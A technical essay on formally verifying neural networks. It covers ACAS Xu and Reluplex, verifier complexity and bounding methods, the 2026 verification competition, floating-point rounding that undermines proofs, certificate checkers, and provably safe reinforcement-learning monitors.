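To prove the property, a verifier searches for a counterexample and shows that none exists. Each ReLU is either active and passes on its input, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

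A network with two ReLUs shows why the patterns matter. Let

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1,$$

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) is never above 1. The simplest method computes an interval for each ReLU separately. Both output values between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is true but too weak, because the two ReLUs can't both reach 1 for the same x. Splitting at 0 solves the problem. For x ≥ 0 only the first ReLU is active and f(x) = x, and for x ≤ 0 only the second is active and f(x) = −x. The maximum is 1 in both cases.

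Katz and colleagues use a two-ReLU network with the same equations as an example and describe its output as always identical to its input. The equations give an output of |x|, which equals the input only when x ≥ 0.

Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. It starts from values that may violate some of the ReLUs, such as an output of 0.5 where the input is 0, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. A split also narrows the possible inputs of other ReLUs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer be negative must be active. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex proved the third property for 42 networks in just under 8 hours, with an average of 1,240 splits per network.

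Other properties were harder to verify. The first limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took four and a half days to prove it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the seventh property, which states that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. For the eighth, it found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

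The second property states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the proof attempt revealed that the developers' original requirement was stricter than necessary.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given network satisfies a set of linear constraints on the input and the resulting output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identified gaps in the argument and repaired them.

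As with Bayesian networks, the proof of hardness encodes a logical puzzle about on–off switches. Each input xᵢ represents a switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The requirement "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off" becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_3-(1-x_8)\big),$$

which is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up these values for all the requirements. The sum can equal the number of requirements only if the puzzle has a solution.

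However, the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, which don't correspond to any setting of a switch. The extra nodes that Katz and colleagues used to exclude such values let some of them through. Sälzer and Lange instead require that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12.$$

The left side is the function f from above, shifted by ½. It equals |x − ½|, which is ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

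The problem is in NP because, given the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs for a suitable input, one can find such an input by solving one linear program. Trying every pattern therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Limiting the number of layers doesn't help, since Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, proves that the problem is also in NP for all other piecewise linear activation functions.

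So unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every network. But that doesn't determine how long it takes to check a particular network with 300 ReLUs. Even networks built from logical puzzles can be easy to check. The annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 of them, made from random puzzles with up to 100 switches. Four tools solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

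A single counterexample is enough to show that a property is false. NP-completeness suggests, however, that a true property may have no short proof, because a verifier may have to rule out a huge number of cases. Complexity theorists expect that for some networks no method of proof avoids this.

### Bounding with lines

The most successful verifiers split less because they compute better bounds. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of intervals. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

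$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example f, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels and f(x) ≤ 1. This is the true maximum, and it took no splitting. Intervals fail here because they discard the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

In a larger network, the tool combines such lines through all the layers to bound the output by a linear function of the inputs. The largest value of a linear function over a range of inputs is easy to compute. The slopes α can be chosen freely, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

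Lines are not always enough. Consider

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right),\qquad -1\le x\le1.$$

The true maximum of g is ½. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 1, and linear bounds give ¾ with the best choice, α = ½. Neither proves that g(x) ≤ 0.6, so we have to split on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and g(x) = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is exactly x, and choosing α = 1 for the second gives g(x) ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½ without splitting the second ReLU.

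This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem, and if that doesn't settle the question, it picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, with the ReLU active in one and inactive in the other. It discards every case that the bounds settle and splits the others again. Verifiers usually also search for counterexamples directly, for instance by following the gradient. α,β-CROWN accounts for earlier splits when it computes new bounds and runs these calculations on a graphics processor. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with each ReLU.

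The competition results give a rough idea of how much this helps. SuperSimple, which deliberately uses only a gradient search and linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although SuperSimple also skipped some benchmarks.

### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the competition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks that year. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

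Most of the image benchmarks are about local robustness: small changes to an image must not change its label. For a network h and an image x, the property is

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta\ \Longrightarrow\ h(x')=h(x),$$

where the left side means that no pixel value changes by more than δ. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
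| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu since Reluplex. Judging by the order in which Ladner and colleagues list the results, the tool PyRAT proved the first property for all 45 networks in under 3 seconds each. The seventh property, on which Reluplex timed out, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The third property is false for the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. Those networks cover cases where the aircraft have at least a minute before losing vertical separation, so "clear of conflict"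 may well be good advice there.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers are harder to bound. The transformers' designers had already cut them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The share of problems solved also depends on how the problems were chosen, since the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude those that a simple method could solve.

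According to the results, another tool, ACT, proved all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that it did, because the designers also removed most problems with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "true" would have looked almost perfect. ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Some of the incorrect answers were counterexamples that didn't work, which are easy to detect. A wrong claim that a property holds is more dangerous, because it is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Most of these verifiers don't produce proofs that an independent checker could confirm, and rounding error adds further doubt, so their results are less trustworthy than a theorem in Lean or Isabelle. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require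 checkable proofs.

### Training for verifiability

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it represents its function. ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, because the bounds prove fewer of its ReLUs always active or always inactive. Training can make a network easier to verify. One common method computes interval bounds on the outputs for all small changes to each training image, and reduces the loss for the worst outputs that these bounds allow. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

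Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with a variant of this method. One was tested on CIFAR-10 images in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 2. The network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66.0% of the test images the classification was correct and no allowed change would alter it. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6%. For most of the other correctly classified images, an allowed change does fool the network.

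Requiring more robustness lowers accuracy. When the same type of network had to withstand changes of up to 8, its ordinary accuracy fell to 57.2% and its proved accuracy to 35.5%. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 network for which Bazinet and colleagues computed error bounds classified 94.2% of test images correctly, but it was not trained to be verifiable and may have had a different architecture.

Some of the lost accuracy is due to the verifier. A wider network that had to withstand changes of up to 2 had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower proved accuracy (60.3%). α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of its images. If all of those images are robust, the wider network is more robust than the other, and a faster verifier could prove this without any change to the network.

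### Specifications for perception

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the inputs are physical quantities and engineers know roughly what the advice should be. Engineers can also compare the network's advice with the lookup table. A camera image is a list of pixel values, and Seshia and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a comparable rule for which lists show a pedestrian.

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, we would need a set P of all images that show one and a proof that the network answers "pedestrian" for every image in P. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) says that even the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

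People can write down local robustness as a formal property because it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but it is much weaker than recognizing pedestrians correctly. A robustness proof for a photograph of a pedestrian covers nearly identical photographs, but not photographs of the same person from another angle. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, the proof shows that it also misclassifies all the nearly identical ones.

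We can't require robustness around every possible image, because any network with more than one label and continuously varying scores has images at the boundary between labels, where a tiny change alters the answer. Katz and colleagues suggest requiring instead that a small change to an image never changes the scores by more than a fixed amount. Proving this takes two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the changed image, and they managed it only for small networks.

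Several competition benchmarks are meant to represent more meaningful changes. One covers slight movements and turns of an indoor camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. It turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space and draws a box around them, and the network must give the same answer everywhere in the box. But the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and may leave out paraphrases that nobody thought of.

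A third approach uses a second neural network to generate the images. In one benchmark, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. Each property is that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly for a range of these inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers infinitely many pictures, but only those the generator can produce. Applying this approach to pedestrians would require a generator that produces every realistic image of a pedestrian, and proving that it does would again require a definition of P.

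## Rounding error: when the proved network is not the one that runs

Most proofs about trained networks, including those for ACAS Xu, treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. The program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't store odd numbers above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. As a result, the order of addition matters:

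$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad (16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1.$$

On the left, the computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. On the right, nothing needs rounding.

Computing a network layer involves long sums, and different programs add the terms in different orders, which can change the rounding error. Verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact because this makes the mathematics much simpler. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, an exact network is a linear function, but rounding turns it into a step function with a vast number of steps.

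Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

### Counterexamples to verified claims

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs that break robustness claims a verifier had already accepted. They trained small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify, a verifier that, given enough time, should either prove a property or find a counterexample. The search had three steps:

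1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would have lost the proof.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change to this image that came closest to altering its label.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, staying within the allowed range, and kept those that brought the label closer to changing.

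They tried 32 images from each collection on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed change that altered the label. Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image from the second step.

The images had carefully chosen brightness levels, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures happen by accident. Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of 0.09999, because someone who supplies the network can enlarge its rounding errors. They built a network with one neuron exactly on the edge of becoming active. CROWN, which computes linear bounds like those in α,β-CROWN, accepted the network as robust, but all five implementations had counterexamples.

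Murray's experiments compared ordinary networks with sabotaged ones, using a formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues that certifies robustness in exact fractions. For an input x, let m(x) be the gap between the highest class score and the score of another class. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this gap can change with the input. If m(x) > Lε for every other class, no change of size up to ε can alter the label.

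For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, values far too small to matter. A search at the usual ε found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic and leaves L the same, but in floating-point arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the cancellation.

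The sabotaged network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those certified. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. So rounding is a minor problem for people who trained the network themselves, but it is serious when verification is used to decide whether to trust a stranger's network.

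### Correct bounds on the wrong number

Some verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that this guarantee does not carry over to the deployed network.

Suppose the deployed program adds the terms of the sum above in the first order and the verifier adds them in the second. The verifier doesn't need to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. Those bounds are correct for the exact sum, but the deployed program computes 0.

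An attacker can exploit this by building a network that computes the sum s from constants and adds 1,000 × (1 − s) to the score of one class. This term is 0 in exact arithmetic and in the verifier's order, but 1,000 in the deployed order, so the deployed network almost always chooses that class. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

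To rule this out, a verifier could model the exact order of operations, but that order is often unknown. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't contain enough detail about the implementation. Some researchers instead write the network as a C program and verify that. On graphics processors, the order can also vary with how the hardware schedules the work. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that work out the order by experiment, and libraries that make results reproducible but run considerably slower.

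### Bounding the error for every order

Murray's repair is to bound the rounding error so that the order doesn't matter. In the standard model of 32-bit arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u = 2⁻²⁴. This assumes that no number becomes too large to store, and it omits a tiny extra error for results near zero. A sum of n products wⱼzⱼ then differs from its exact value by at most

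$$\big((1+u)^n-1\big)\sum_{j}|w_j z_j|.$$

For the three-term sum above, the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, which gives a bound of about 6. The actual error is 1, so the bound holds but is loose.

Murray carries these bounds from layer to layer. If D bounds the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a difference and β is the new rounding error. A separate check ensures that no number gets too large. The condition for a certificate becomes

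$$\hat m(x)\ >\ L\varepsilon+E_{x}+E_{\text{near}}.$$

Here m̂(x) is the gap that the deployed network computes, E_x bounds its rounding error at x, and E_near bounds that error at every input within ε of x. The condition needs both error bounds because L applies only to the exact network. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant that could account for this error.

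The new check rejected every certificate for which Murray had a counterexample, and it takes milliseconds per image. It also rejected a few valid certificates, and more on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a 64-bit version before deployment recovered most of them. The bounds become nearly useless at low precision. For a sum of 1,000 products, the factor in the error bound is about 0.006% with 32-bit numbers but 63% with 16-bit numbers, which people often use for speed.

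Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code. The machine-checked proof assumes one order of addition, and a textbook result extends it to other orders. Methods such as Winograd, which don't compute the sums directly, need a different analysis.

Another repair is to avoid floating-point numbers in the network. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the order makes no difference. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, gives a bit-by-bit model of networks that use integer arithmetic. It translates verification into an optimisation problem, but the programs that solve such problems typically use floating-point numbers, so the verifier may still make rounding errors.

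### Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, as the 2026 competition showed. Proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. It is easier to have the verifier output a certificate and to prove that a small program that checks it is correct.

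Suppose that, with the state of every ReLU fixed, a counterexample would have to satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the first. By the Farkas lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives a contradiction like this. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them can take a long search. A certificate for a whole network is a tree of ReLU splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

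The verifier Marabou produces such trees, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker, Imarabou, that uses exact arithmetic, in a language that also lets them prove theorems about it. They proved that a valid list of multipliers rules out a solution and that each split covers all cases. They left the proof that the complete checker is sound for future work. On 90 problems from robot navigation, Imarabou averaged about 106 seconds per certificate, while the built-in checker averaged 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make proofs easier, and they expect to reduce it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which any solver can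 supply the multipliers as fractions.

Exact checking removes only the verifier's rounding errors. Even a correct certificate for one of Jia and Rinard's dimmed images would apply only to the network computed in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network would still misclassify the altered version of that image. A guarantee for the deployed network also needs a bound on its rounding error, like Murray's.

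### TorchLean and the drift between models

Even without rounding, the verifier's network can differ from the one that runs. Developers usually write a model as a PyTorch program and export it to a file for the verifier. Some exporters run the program once and record its operations. Suppose the program brightens dark images, but the exporter recorded a run on a bright image. The exported network then has no brightening step, so a proof about it doesn't apply to the original program on dark images.

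George and colleagues list other mismatches, such as different padding at the edges of an image or a faulty mask that lets a language model use later words to predict earlier ones. Such errors often don't crash the program. For example, a program that should add one number per class to a table of scores might add one number per image instead. If there are 10 classes and 10 images, the table has the right shape either way.

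TorchLean addresses this by using one graph of operations to run a model, differentiate it and prove things about it. The graph can be evaluated with different kinds of arithmetic. If it computes (a + b) − a, with a = 16,777,216 and b = 1, exact real arithmetic gives 1 and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0. Interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up gives the range from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

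TorchLean defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in two ways. One definition computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which suits proofs. The other works bit by bit and can run as a program. George and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree on basic arithmetic unless a result overflows or is undefined. The bit-level version is extremely slow. One search for inputs on which a neural controller fails took 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds with PyTorch.

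Practical runs therefore use faster arithmetic that Lean cannot reason about. This and several other parts remain outside the proofs:

- **Hardware arithmetic.** Nobody has proved that a particular processor's 32-bit arithmetic matches TorchLean's definition.
- **GPU kernels.** These are the routines that run on graphics processors. Each has a contract stating that its result should match the corresponding operation in the graph, under conditions such as a given order of addition. Users can test these contracts, but nobody has proved them.
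- **Translation.** George and colleagues proved that the translation from program to graph is correct for a restricted class of models, but not for every TorchLean program.
- **Imported models.** A model built elsewhere still has to pass through an exporter. For problems in the competition's format, a Python script converts the ONNX file.
- **Functions such as the exponential.** TorchLean can take rigorous bounds on these from an external library, which it has to trust.

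Lean can check the certificates that external verifiers produce, so those verifiers don't have to be on this list. On 30 MNIST problems, TorchLean's own methods proved at most 6, while an external program found bounds sufficient for 13. George and colleagues count the external results as proved only after Lean has checked them. However, the 6 proofs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so they too depend on an assumption about the hardware.

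### Limits in principle

Rounding makes verification harder in practice but doesn't make it undecidable. An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, so if each is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations. If the order of operations is fixed, running the network on all of them would settle any question about its outputs. If the order can vary, there are still only finitely many orders to try. Such a search would take far too long, but it would eventually end, so verification doesn't face the kind of obstacle that the halting problem creates.

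A network can also be easy to verify despite rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every function from floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 to floating-point outputs, there is a floating-point network that computes it exactly. Simple interval bounds on that network also give the function's exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, some network gives the same answers and is easy to prove robust.

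The theorem holds even for networks without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps. In exact arithmetic, such networks could compute only linear functions, but rounding makes them nonlinear. For example, computing (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 rounds a number x between 0 and 100 to a nearby even number.

Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks reach over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Their theorem implies that, if an accurate and robust classifier exists, this gap isn't caused by a limit on what floating-point networks can represent. But the theorem doesn't show how to train a better network, and it assumes that the computer always adds from left to right.

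Engineers can prove that a chip's design follows the floating-point standard, but, as with seL4, they still have to assume that the physical chip works.

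## Learned controllers in a partly known environment

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and the aircraft's turns change the system's next input. Because the controller and the aircraft form a closed loop, the networks could satisfy all ten properties, even with every rounding error accounted for, and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

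In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed loop safe but found collisions, usually after less than a minute of computing. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verification competition still used only the original ten properties for ACAS Xu in 2025.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran assumed nearly ideal conditions:

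- The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed.
- The aircraft with ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed. It turns by exactly 1.5 degrees per second in a weak turn and 3 degrees per second in a strong one.
- It follows all advice exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.

An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. It counts as a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

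Most starting positions are harmless, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advice, and whether the difference in altitude was changing. For each set, the search has three steps:

1. Take the advice that was in force during the last second, such as a strong right turn, and run the equations of motion backwards to find where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
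2. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep only the states in which a network would really have advised a strong right turn.
3. Repeat this from the remaining states, one second at a time. If no states remain, no encounter can lead to this set of collisions. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

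The search only runs the networks, without analysing their ReLUs, so it works for networks of any size or type. But it analyses a modified system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so Bak and Tran checked the collisions it found by replaying them on the original networks. They also proved that repeatedly halving the grid spacing eventually gives either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

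In one collision, the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If neither turned, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds. Following this advice takes the aircraft across the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

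The idealised assumptions do little to weaken this result, because they need to hold, at least roughly, in only one encounter for a collision to occur. A proof of safety would need them to hold in every encounter.

Simulation can miss such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. Batches averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In the converging-altitude collisions, the aircraft with ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

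The search also produced a proof that, under the assumptions above, the rounded system is safe if the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, but engineers could make it apply by building the rounding into the system.

### False assumptions and missing ones

Even if the proof had succeeded for all speeds, some of its assumptions would be false, since real intruders turn and real pilots take time to respond. Because these assumptions are written down, engineers can measure how wrong they are, weaken them and try the proof again, for example by allowing the intruder to turn by up to one degree per second.

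An assumption that nobody wrote down is harder to deal with. Bak and Tran's model contains two aircraft and has no variables that could describe a third, so the list of assumptions doesn't mention that a third must be absent. If one appears, the theorem is still true but implies nothing about a collision with it.

Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables of city traffic. They contrast it with the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, which exchange data with the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface. City traffic has no such interface, and it includes people. Engineers can learn a model of human drivers from data, but its accuracy depends on the data and on which features the designer chose. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the theorem to cover the uncertainty in the learned model.

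Their proposal that a system should monitor its own assumptions works best for detecting false assumptions, and only if the sensors measure the relevant quantities. A monitor can sometimes detect a missing variable through its effects. If a model leaves out ice, a car braking on an icy road will slow down less than the model predicts. But a pedestrian who steps into the road doesn't change how the car moves, so a monitor that checks only the car's motion won't detect the pedestrian.

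### When the data change

The main assumption about the environment behind guarantees that come from data is that training examples and new cases are i.i.d. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this assumption "always invalid to some degree", because the data a system receives in use rarely exactly match the training distribution.

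A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a mail filter misclassifies 1% of ordinary messages and 50% of messages about cryptocurrency, which make up 2% of the mail. Its error is

$$0.98\times1\%+0.02\times50\%\approx2\%.$$

If cryptocurrency messages grow to 40% of the mail, the error becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%, although the filter hasn't changed. A PAC bound of 3% for the old mail would still be true, but it would no longer apply to the new mix.

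One can extend the bound to a new distribution Q:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\sup_E\,|P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

The last term is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases. In the example it is at least 38 percentage points, since the share of cryptocurrency messages rose from 2% to 40%. Someone has to know or estimate this term, and that requires information about Q that nobody has before the change happens.

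In a closed loop, the i.i.d. assumption fails even if the outside world stays the same. Each input depends on the controller's previous actions, so the inputs aren't independent, and a different controller will encounter different inputs. For example, a network that learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers has few training examples of a car near the edge of the road, but its own small errors can take the car there.

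Proofs that cover every input in a range, such as those about ACAS Xu, don't have this weakness, because they hold however often each input occurs. They stop applying only when an input falls outside the range.

### Learning after deployment

If a system keeps learning in use, each update changes its weights, and a proof about the old weights no longer applies. Learning during use is common in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system also has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows, to find out whether they are. While exploring, it may depart from a safe way of acting that it has already found.

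Engineers could verify each new version and keep the old one running until the proof is complete. That is practical for occasional updates to small networks, but not for a system that learns from every action. It also doesn't help a system that has to explore safely before it has learned anything.

### Proving a monitor instead of the learner

Another solution is to leave the learner out of the proof. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer put a small monitor between the learner and the machine and prove that the actions the monitor permits are safe. The Future of Life Institute funded this work under the same programme that funded Aiken's.

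Their example is cruise control that follows another car. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which it is closing, and b the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a crash if

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the system makes a new decision every T seconds, the monitor permits an acceleration a only if this condition will still hold T seconds later:

$$p-vT-\tfrac12aT^2\ \ge\ \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

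With b = 5 m/s², T = 1 second and v = 10 m/s, the car may coast if the gap is at least 20 metres and accelerate at 2 m/s² if it is at least 25.4 metres. It may always brake at full force.

The proof of safety is by induction. The first condition holds at the start, and every permitted action preserves it until the next decision. While it holds, the cars can't have collided. The proof covers trips of any length. It doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions, so it applies to any learner, during and after training. Fulton and Platzer did the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. KeYmaera X also generates the monitor from the model and proves that the monitor checks the right conditions.

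A simple learning algorithm was tested in simulation with and without the monitor, from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the disturbed environment, the gap had a 5% probability of shrinking suddenly, which the model didn't allow for.

| Environment | Monitor | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
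| Disturbed | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitor prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem guarantees. But the car followed well from fewer than 4% of the starting states, because it usually braked too much and lost the car in front. It did even worse without the monitor. The guarantee covers only crashes, so a car could satisfy it by always braking.

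The theorem assumes an accurate model, so the five crashes in the disturbed environment don't contradict it. A second monitor compares each movement of the cars with the model's equations. When the two don't match, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the learner choose any action, because restrictions based on the model are no longer justified. The low number of crashes is encouraging, but it is an experimental result, not a guarantee. The number rose to 41 when disturbances had a probability of 50%. The second monitor can detect a disturbance only after it has moved a car.

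*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) weakened the assumption that a single known model is correct. Its system starts with several candidate models and discards any that an observation contradicts. It permits an action only if the action is safe in all the remaining models. Suppose one model gives the car's maximum braking as 5 m/s² and another as 2.5 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car may coast only if the gap is at least 30 metres. Once the system has ruled out the weaker brakes, 20 metres is enough.

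Fulton and Platzer proved that the system never enters an unsafe state if at least one of the candidate models is accurate. In a simulation where an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration, the system had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the earlier method. The simulation used monitors that they had translated into Python by hand, so the proof doesn't cover the code that ran.

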